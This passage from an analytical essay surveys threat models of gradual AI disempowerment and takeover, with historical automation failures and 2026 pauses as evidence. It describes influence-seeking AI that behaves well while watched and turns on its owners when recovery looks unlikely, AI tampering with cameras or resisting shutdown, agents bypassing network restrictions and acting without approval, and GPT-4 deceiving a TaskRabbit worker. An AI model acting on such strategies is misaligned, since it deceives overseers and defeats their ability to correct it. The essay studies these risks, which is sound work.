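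The persuasion experiments partly support this. The AI at full speed made about three times as many claims as the slowed-down version but was only about four points more persuasive, so extra resources bring diminishing returns within a conversation. But people have to come across content before they can prefer it, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. They add that if everyone has equally good AI, influence may pass to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. People could then keep their money and choose whatever content they liked, but a few developers would decide which arguments they could hear from an AI.

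## Sudden failures in automated institutions

Two of the accounts of gradual disempowerment end in a sudden breakdown. In the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems that had seemed reliable stop cooperating during a crisis. In Kasirzadeh's account, a society weakened by many smaller harms cannot recover from a shock. This could happen even if the AI systems understood almost nothing, whereas Christiano's breakdown requires systems that understand a great deal.

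### Good behaviour while it pays

Influence-seeking systems do well in training because good performance earns them more influence. Christiano fears that they will be common because many different goals make influence useful, whereas the goal that developers intend is much more specific. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system in small steps, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. After that point, however, a slightly stronger drive for influence would improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal.

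Developers would find it hard to find and remove influence-seeking systems. If they favour systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano argues that any defence has to know more than the system it is meant to catch. People would eventually have to automate the defence, and the automated defenders might seek influence too. The systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice so that people consulted them more. Occasionally one would fail badly, such as an automated company that disappeared with the money. But if people dealt well with the small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to reduce their dependence on the systems.

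An automated system that values its influence has reason to turn on its owners once they become too unlikely to recover from many such systems failing together. In a hypothetical example, a system's influence is worth 10 to it as long as it behaves. If it turns on its owners, it ends up with 50 if they cannot recover, and nothing if they recover and shut it down. It therefore gains by turning on them only if the chance that they cannot recover is above 20%. In a quiet year that chance might be 1%, so the system behaves perfectly and tests of its conduct find nothing wrong. After a cyberattack that closes the banks, the chance might be 30%. Every system with the same goals and the same estimate would then turn at the same time, without coordinating.

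Such a system has to judge whether people could recover from an event that has never happened. Christiano expects machine learning to produce systems that "have a detailed understanding of the world", and says the problem begins when training searches over systems that understand it "well enough". The general world-model objection therefore does apply to this part of his account. The novelty objection is especially strong here, because no training data include an unrecoverable breakdown. A lack of physical knowledge would also matter, since recovery depends partly on repair crews and spare parts. A system with a poor world model might act against its owners in the quiet year, when they could easily shut it down, and so warn everyone of the danger.

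The objection applies only while the weakness lasts, and Christiano was describing systems he expected eventually. There is also little evidence of influence-seeking. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without required approval, but exceeding their authority is not the same as trying to gain influence.

Part of the crisis Christiano describes could happen even if no AI system had hidden motives, as long as institutions depended on software that copes badly with unfamiliar conditions. As a shock pushes conditions further from those the systems were trained on, ordinary automated systems start to fail and frightened people make mistakes. Each failure makes conditions less familiar for the remaining systems.

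### Acting without foresight

LeCun himself has warned about this kind of dependence. In his April 2026 lecture, according to Brown University, he said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences was "a very bad way to produce an action" and might be dangerous. In a Davos interview that January, he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). He also dismissed extinction scenarios in that interview and said the real danger was that a few companies would control the AI systems through which people get their information.

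These views are compatible if the disasters he expects are survivable. But his warning implies that the weakness cited in the world-model objection can itself cause harm, because competition and tight budgets may lead institutions to delegate decisions to systems that can't foresee the consequences. Governments and markets have already delegated decisions to much simpler software, and three cases show what happened when it went wrong.

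### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used to compare the income that benefit recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, staff checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. In 2015 the government approved a largely automated version, which became known as Robodebt. The government expected it, along with some related measures, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

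The new system asked recipients to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, it divided that income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The system spreads her A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. The agency could add a 10% penalty, even though she had declared everything correctly and the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

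Automation let the agency repeat this mistake on a much larger scale. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the official inquiry's overview, reports that the agency went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. The agency left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Some were asked for payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

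Newspapers were reporting obviously wrong debts by December 2016, but the government relied on averaging alone until November 2019. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the proposal to ministers did not mention averaging. The ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited his report against critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the ombudsman.

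Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The agency corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to seek advice from its most senior legal adviser, who said that averages alone could not prove a debt.

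The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The inquiry linked the scheme to multiple suicides, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025). The courts approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says some payments will not begin until mid-2028.

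Robodebt did not use anything that most people would call AI. Its only model of a worker was the assumption that earnings never change from one fortnight to the next. A system with a better world model might have detected the flaw, but the government's own lawyers had already pointed out the legal problem. The expected savings depended on removing from the process the staff who would have caught the errors.

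### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for part of its search for fraud, scoring claims for childcare benefit by their risk of being incorrect. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. According to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), researchers at Amnesty International concluded that this gave applicants of other nationalities higher risk scores. An error in how such a model treats a feature affects everyone who shares that feature, rather than people at random.

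The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and penalised families on suspicion alone. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how Chermaine Leysner received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The public did not learn about the algorithm until 2019, by which time the authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly from low-income families. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

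The software's share of the blame is unclear. In its FAQ *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty calls the algorithm a small but important part of the scandal. Although software can choose whom to suspect, people decided to punish families on suspicion alone.

More than 69,000 people applied for redress, and officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that recognised victims had received an average of about €40,400 and that it had paid over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. These payment figures imply about 42,000 recognised parents. Redress has also been hard to get right, as parliament has since questioned whether some people received too much.

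### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report that the two US market regulators published that September, an investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price.

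This rule was dangerous because trading volume can rise without any new long-term buyers. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, so a program can sell more without moving the price. But that afternoon, fast automated traders were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. If this raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900. Its selling pushed prices down, other programs sold or withdrew in response, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent.

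An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and buyers began to return. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. There is still dispute over how much of the crash the fund's program caused, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing fake orders that day. But none of the programs involved needed to understand the market to contribute to the crash.

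### Noticing a failure and stopping it

Sceptics can reasonably argue that these cases support their view. Weak systems make errors that outsiders recognise, and people eventually stopped all three failures. Journalists found incorrect Robodebt notices within about three months of the full launch. A system would need to be far more capable than Robodebt's averaging formula to hide its errors from every investigator.

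Robodebt continued for almost three years after its errors became public, whereas the flash crash lasted minutes. The crash ended quickly because traders were losing their own money, could see that the prices made no sense, and had a safeguard designed to interrupt trading. The people who received false debts were often poor and could not see how the agency had calculated the amounts, while those running the scheme had a savings target to meet. How quickly each failure was corrected depended less on how obvious the error was than on who lost money because of it and who had the power to stop it.

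Officials concealed the problems with Robodebt themselves, so concealment did not require a clever machine either. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry into the scheme, found it disheartening that the official checks had failed. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reproduces a passage in which she named four bodies that had not hindered the scheme, including the ombudsman and the tribunal. These bodies were independent of the software but relied on the agency's account of it.

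People know about these failures because someone eventually exposed them, so a list of famous cases makes correction look more reliable than it is. An automated system that wrongly turned down a few claimants in every town might never appear on such a list.

### How smaller failures could add up

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex whole affect one another, to describe what happens when failures overlap. A disturbance in one system, such as a software fault or a trading error, spreads to the systems that depend on it. It can grow because one system builds on another's faulty output, or because the effects return to the system where they began. Once the accumulated stress passes some threshold, a small push causes an abrupt change. In her 2040 story, the push is the cyberattack that causes the blackouts.

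A country can lose the ability to recover from a major shock because people repair its institutions more slowly, even if AI does no more damage than before. Suppose that AI causes 10 serious weaknesses in the country's institutions every year, and that each year people repair half of all the weaknesses that exist. The number left at the end of each year settles at 10. If AI starts causing 20 a year, it settles at 20. But if AI still causes 10 a year and people can repair only a tenth of the weaknesses, because experienced staff have left or nobody believes official warnings, the number climbs towards 90. If the country could not recover from a major shock with more than 60 weaknesses, it would reach that point in the tenth year after repair slowed.

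Accumulating harms are therefore not enough on their own. Kasirzadeh includes this second condition, arguing that a society becomes less able to correct itself as harms build up. But nobody has measured how fast either change happens, and she acknowledges that researchers still have to build the models and test them against historical data. She responds to the objection that such a process is too complex to predict by arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor many sectors for early warning signs, as financial regulators do for banks.

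Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who resist, organise and change course, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, but it does apply to her 2040 story, in which people respond to years of harm mainly with distrust.

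Evidence from Robodebt is mixed on whether one failure makes the next more likely. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and considering a body to audit them. Anti-corruption investigators reported in 2026 that the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the ombudsman had been made. On paper, Australia is now better able to correct such errors, but it is unclear whether people will keep the skills to use these safeguards.

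### Failure through human incompetence

Kendiukhov thinks researchers spend too little time on catastrophes in which people respond badly to AI that is not overwhelmingly intelligent. He argues that most takeover stories give the AI extraordinary abilities because they assume a fairly competent opponent. He describes more mundane possibilities, such as a ministry ordering a developer to switch off its safety measures to meet a deadline, a company rejecting a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%, or officials playing down early deaths. In his scenario, people openly help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

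The low competence in these scenarios is mostly human. Kendiukhov's AI systems are slightly above human level in the relevant fields and can do new scientific work, such as helping sympathisers develop a supervirus. The world-model objection therefore still applies to them, although they need far less ability than a machine would need to defeat a well-organised civilisation.

*Slopworld 2035*, a short story with commentary, goes further and imagines a catastrophe caused by AI that is less intelligent than people. A company replaces architects with a chatbot that puts basements in the wrong place and fits windows that overheat the flats. Customers accept its designs because they are cheap. Other industries follow, and the remaining experts spend their time patching mistakes. When planes crash and the power fails, the companies and politicians who profit from the AI blame someone else. An automated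 warning system then mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. *Slopworld 2035* describes its own story as very unlikely.

A commenter on Kendiukhov's post gives a good reason to doubt that weak AI would destroy humanity. AI development itself depends on many things working. If AI systems filled the internet with scams and faulty code, and corrupted chip designs, large AI projects would become difficult long before everyone was dead. People might go back to paper, with some AI systems still causing trouble. The world would be badly damaged, but the damage would also have limited the spread of AI. Kendiukhov hopes for a severe near miss that frightens institutions into taking more care.

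Past corrections depended on people surviving the first serious error with time to act on it, and this reply assumes they will again. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash, and Australia could refund most of the money, though it could not undo the suicides. In *Slopworld 2035*, the harm grows from bad buildings to the end of civilisation only because someone connects unreliable software to nuclear weapons. The danger from weak systems therefore depends less on how many decisions people delegate than on whether any of those decisions are irreversible.

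## Whether people who still do the physical work could regain control

A slow loss of influence to AI looks easier to undo than a decision to let software launch nuclear weapons, which a government may get no chance to reverse. As long as people run the power stations, chip plants, farms and armies, they could in principle stop the machines whenever they agreed to. By Sienicki and Sienicki's criteria, the loss is permanent only once every realistic means of reversing it has gone, and physical work is the most obvious means people would still have.

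### How losses in one system spread to others

The economy, culture and the state can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can also spread through the same connections. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and the public's view of smoking. If AI weakened people's hold on the economy, whoever gained that economic power could use it to influence governments and the media in the same way.

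"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that fixing one system can weaken another. A government that shields people from manipulative AI-made content gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more control over the government would limit that power, but it would also let beliefs that voters had picked up from AI-made culture influence the government. One of the paper's co-authors, replying to Davidson online, said the most worrying possibility was that people come to think it good to hand power to AI as fast as possible. That belief would weaken their control over firms and governments at the same time.

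A made-up example shows how much the connections between the systems matter. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three systems and lose 2 points a year in each to competition from AI. They also win back 1 point a year for every 10 they have lost in that system. If the systems were separate, the loss in each would settle at 20 points. Now suppose that every 10 points lost in one system also caused a further loss of 1 point a year in each of the others. People would then run out of influence in all three systems in the nineteenth year. If they won back 3 points a year for every 10 lost, the loss in each would settle at 20 again, even with these connections.

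The argument requires the connections to be stronger than people's ability to recover, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate neither. Davidson asked why three systems that start in good order would not keep one another in good order. The best answer is that competition is an outside force pushing all three in the same direction, like the 2 points a year in the example. If that push is weak, or if people respond to it strongly, the systems may well stay where they are.

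### Resistance, and problems that arrive slowly

Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people who fight back, and gives examples of such resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win limits on AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that developers train on. Jedlička expects stronger resistance because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. The prospect of advanced AI could even provoke a political upheaval that changes the technology's course before it arrives.

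Jedlička also points out that the EU, China and the United States already treat AI very differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of human control, so people would have to lose control in all of these places. They could answer that a country that held back on AI would lose ground to its rivals, but such a country might still survive with people in charge.

The history Jedlička cites is less encouraging than the argument suggests. The machine-breakers lost, and mechanised looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks, and that past recoveries don't guarantee that people could recover from AI systems cleverer than they are. Opponents of AI also face people whose jobs and savings depend on it, whom Jedlička expects to form a powerful bloc.

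In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson makes a simpler case for optimism. A gradual loss of control would give people years to study the problem as it happened, with help from powerful AI, whereas a sudden AI takeover or coup might be too late to stop by the time it became visible, and its instigators would fight back. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of them could be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed, so they would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is a different danger.

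People may have less time to regain control than the word "gradual" implies. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that only about a year might pass between people losing the ability to steer society and robots taking over, because he expects technology to be advancing extremely fast by then. Davidson also assumes that people will act once they understand, but Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers exposed it.

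Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that waiting could be harmful because institutions that move from crisis to crisis lose the staff who plan ahead, and eventually rebuilding that expertise costs more than anyone will pay. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if citizens have formal ways of contesting automated decisions. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from records of real institutions, so they show that the argument is consistent but are not a forecast.

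### Brakes that people applied in 2026

Texas provides a recent test of whether people can stop the growth of AI by controlling something physical. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's power grid. The same day, ERCOT, the grid's operator, stopped approving power for new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

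The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, although the audit's findings were not due until 10 December, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 28 November, almost 17 weeks into the grid pause, there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it. Projects in the affected queue had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand, though the head of the state's utility regulator said that much of this would never be built.

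Some construction permits also went through during the pause. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story published by La Nación, reports that two campaign groups noticed this in October. The agency said it suspended those permits. It then shut down its whole automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms, which it could do because it still had staff who knew how to review them.

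Voters also helped. Democrats and Republicans across Texas opposed data centres because of their effects on electricity supply, water and pollution. On 3 November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. She takes office in January. In the meantime, the environmental agency has issued a pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, FOX 7 Austin reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

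AI companies have also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause after another agent got past its network restrictions. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident of extra safeguards. But by November Epoch AI was testing a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause held back new models for little more than two months at most.

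Legal limits can last far longer, if they take effect. Since May 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. A company may try to avoid this rule by arguing that an employee who clicks "approve" has made the decision. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act was due to add stricter duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

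These cases count against the view that societies would lose control to AI without resisting. But people stopped only new buildings, training runs and approvals, and left running systems alone. Nobody in Texas had to choose between keeping an AI system and keeping the hospitals open. When a single governor or company imposed a pause, it also lasted only weeks or months, whereas accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a process that takes decades.

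### The case that force decides in the end

Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, thinks Christiano's account obscures how much depends on physical force. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, he argued that its stories imply that every effective army would by then be robotic and controlled by AI systems, so people could not fight back even if they united. He complained that readers had missed this, citing a Vox article that described people becoming irrelevant and society breaking down, but no military takeover.

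Christiano agreed that robot armies are important in his second failure scenario, in which influence-seeking systems turn on people, and he counts control of the military as a central example of influence. But he expects disaster to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". In his first scenario, where institutions chase poor proxies, he does not expect robot armies to be a concern for some time. Developers could train systems to avoid anything that people would object to on video, including killing people. The problems would instead involve facts too complicated for anyone watching to understand.

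Shulman replied that a system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano thought that most ways of doing this would leave traces that a weaker AI could catch, at least for a long time. They ended up agreeing that machines would eventually control the means of force, but they still differed on emphasis. Christiano wanted to focus on the last moment when people could have changed course, which he thinks comes before the robots take over.

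If people lose control before machines can use force, there will be a period when people still hold the weapons and do the physical work. Christiano expects this period to be short because he expects very rapid progress in every field, including robotics. A sceptic who thinks machines will be slow to learn physical skills should expect it to last for years or decades, and people could use that time to take control back.

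AI systems would stop depending on human labor once machines could do all the work needed to run and build more machines. In a fictional story by Critch and Tsimerman, robots take over production, solar panels replace farms, and humanity goes extinct although nobody intends to kill anyone. Some countries give robots the vote, so people lose their majority as well as their jobs. People protest when food runs short, but they have no economic or political power, and machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the rest starve within a few years of the end of farming.

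To get that far, machines have to mine the metal, build and repair the robots, install the panels and overpower the protesters. If they could do all of it except maintain the equipment in chip plants, the technicians who did that job could halt the economy by stopping work, once its spare chips ran out. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, companies own robots that by 2029 mine and manufacture enough to build more robots, and those companies become strong enough to defy governments. The dates are invented, but the condition is the right one to watch, because machines will depend on human work until they can replace everything they use up, including themselves.

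### The case that opinion is enough

The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that because the governed are always stronger than their rulers, "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards as men, by their opinion.

In Hume's account, part of that opinion is a belief that the present government is about as good as any other that people could easily set up. This belief could keep an AI-run society in place without any robots. A farmer who thinks that AI manages the food supply badly may still support it if he believes that any replacement would be worse, and everyone else may reason the same way. Power station operators would then be able to stop the machines but would not want to.

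An AI system can also pay people to do physical work for it, as the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm already do. In an early example, a test described in OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers set up the test and helped the model, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-4 would have done unprompted. But the worker did the job without knowing who the employer was, and a contractor who lays a cable or guards a gate may not know either.

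Paid workers can refuse to work, but this is effective only if nobody replaces them. Suppose a power company's AI managers need 100 technicians, 1,000 people in the region have the skills, and all of them agree to strike until people are back in charge. The company then offers five times the usual pay. If one in ten accepts, the power stays on even though 900 people refuse. If only 110 people have the skills, 11 holdouts are enough for the strike to succeed. Workers would therefore have the most leverage in scarce trades, such as maintaining chip-making equipment, and the least in jobs that many people can learn in a week. An AI that could coach beginners through skilled work would weaken their leverage further.

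### Off switches that nobody uses

Even obedient AI systems might not help people regain control. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, supposes that developers have solved a minimal version of alignment, so that every AI system can be built to shut down when asked, without resisting, and to do roughly what its owners want. GideonF describes eight ways humanity could still permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation.

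Three of these obstacles depend on the system in which the machines operate. Shutting down AI could become too harmful once people relied on it for everything and had let the alternatives decay. Companies that used their off switches could lose business to those that did not. Countries could fail to coordinate because each would gain most if the others switched off first. The two firms in the earlier example faced the same problem when deciding whether to restore human approval.

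The other routes involve changes to the off switch or to the people who control it. A small group might control the machines on everyone's behalf, or the owners might decide that the machines deserve to be in charge. Legislators might give AI systems a right not to be shut down. AI-made culture might persuade people that shutdown is wrong. Developers might eventually build a system that resists shutdown, and systems that happened to interfere with their off switches might last longer and become more common.

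David Manheim, commenting on the post, objected that it leaves control undefined. He wrote that even if most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre today, they could not reliably force it to. He thought critics could reasonably attribute this powerlessness to concentrated wealth and say it has little to do with AI. David Krueger, a co-author of the 2025 paper, answered that one can see gradual disempowerment as the continuation of such trends. The Texas pause fits Manheim's description fairly well, since it took a governor's order and affected only data centres that were waiting to connect.

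Some of GideonF's routes also rely on force more than they appear to. GideonF grants that a law protecting AI from shutdown could be repealed, but says that if legal means failed, people could not simply overthrow the government because the AI systems would be too powerful. But if soldiers and police officers were still people, the systems' power would consist of what those people were willing to do for them. The routes that depend on cost and coordination avoid this problem because they require only that people who could shut the systems down keep deciding not to.

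### What happened to governments that fell

Past rulers needed people for all their physical work, so past strikes are evidence of how much power that dependence gives workers. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected ministers fled, and a general strike stopped trains, gas, water and electricity in the capital. Many civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and he gave up within a week.

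Iran in 1978 is a closer parallel to a state living on AI revenue. The Shah's government relied on oil income and hardly needed its citizens' taxes, but it still needed the small part of the population that kept the oil flowing. When oil workers went on strike that autumn, they cut off most of the government's oil income. The government collapsed the following February, when the army declared itself neutral.

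Strikes do not always succeed. After generals seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, huge numbers of doctors, teachers, bank staff and railway workers stopped work, but soldiers shot protesters and the generals stayed in power. In East Germany, by contrast, tens of thousands of people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989 past armed police and soldiers who did not fire, and the border opened a month later without a general strike.

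This record fits Shulman's argument well. Outcomes in Iran, Myanmar and East Germany depended heavily on whether armed people obeyed orders, and workers who ran nearly everything could still lose to soldiers who obeyed. A government with robot soldiers would not have to worry about disobedience. The record is reassuring about any period in which armies consist of people, because they can disobey.

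There is little historical evidence about Critch and Tsimerman's closed loop, because no government has ever been able to feed and arm itself without its subjects. But a small group of workers can have power over a government, as Iran's oil workers did. A machine economy that depended on a similarly small group would also be vulnerable to them, though much less so if it could hire replacements quickly, which Kapp could not do.

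Hume's argument also fits, especially in East Germany, where the government fell once its own officials and soldiers stopped believing that it would last. Opinion can change very fast, often surprising even the participants. Jedlička suggests that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning. If so, widespread acceptance of AI rule would be poor evidence that the loss of control was permanent.

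GideonF's worry about the harm a shutdown would cause is harder to dismiss. Strikers in Berlin endured a few days without electricity because they knew what they wanted back, and the elected ministers were waiting to return. People who shut down AI after a generation of dependence might have no working arrangement to return to, and their own families would be among the first to lose light and heat. They would also lack an obvious opponent. A crowd could surround Kapp's offices, and he could resign, but in the gradual accounts thousands of firms and agencies have each delegated a little to AI, and no ruler's departure would reverse that delegation.

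### Where robots stand in late 2026

The physical barrier still exists. Robot arms have welded car bodies for decades, but they repeat prepared movements in controlled spaces. Driverless taxis carry passengers in parts of several American and Chinese cities. By late 2025, companies were testing humanoid robots in car plants and warehouses, and the robotics company 1X had started taking orders for a household robot. A person can operate that robot remotely when it has not learned a chore. This reverses the arrangement in the San Francisco shop, because a person directs the machine's physical work.

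In July 2026, LeCun told an audience that domestic robots still did not exist. Critch and Tsimerman imagined humanoid robots making up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities in 2027, but this was in a story, not a forecast, and robots would have to spread very quickly to match it.

The barrier could still fall soon enough to matter. Part of it is knowledge, which can improve suddenly, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed, though those games involve no real objects. The other part is manufacturing, which cannot jump in this way because each robot has to be built. Suppose there were 100,000 humanoid robots that could do any manual job, and replacing human physical work required a billion. If the number doubled every year, reaching a billion would take about 13 years. If robots built robots quickly enough to double the number every three months, it would take a little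 over three years.

Robots are easier to count than software, which helps people who want to keep their leverage. Nobody can measure exactly how much influence a population has lost, but a government could list the jobs that its power stations, chip plants, farms and army cannot do without, and check each year which of them machines could do unaided. Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could also track how many essential physical jobs still need people, which would show how long people could still force a change.

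A list of the essential jobs that still need people would not show whether those people would use the power their work gives them. If it took thirty years to automate the last of these jobs, people would have thirty years to regain control, but they might grow more dependent on AI instead.

### Losing control and dying out

Permanent disempowerment does not imply extinction, which would need a much longer chain of events. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish both from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. They say that anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why people failed to intervene and why none of the populations scattered around the world survived and adapted.

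In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people starve. But if machines stopped growing food, people who still had land, seeds and tools could grow their own. For people to starve, the machines would therefore have to keep them off the land as well as run an economy without them.

Extinction might also come through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out. It would need no robots or violence. If AI companions and AI-made culture led people to have so few children that each generation was half the size of the one before, a population of 8 billion would take 13 generations, or roughly 400 years, to fall to 1 million. People would have centuries to change their habits, and any group that kept having children would make up a growing share of the population.

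Relative disempowerment requires far less of the machines. How much of a loss it would be depends on what people need to control. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on GideonF's post, compared it with personal autonomy, which means running one's own affairs rather than the whole world. On this view, a human society could stay free inside a larger civilisation that it did not control. Shulman imagined something similar among countries, with AI systems controlling the United States and China while people in Japan still controlled theirs. Such a society would have to keep enough land and energy, and its larger neighbours would have to leave it alone.
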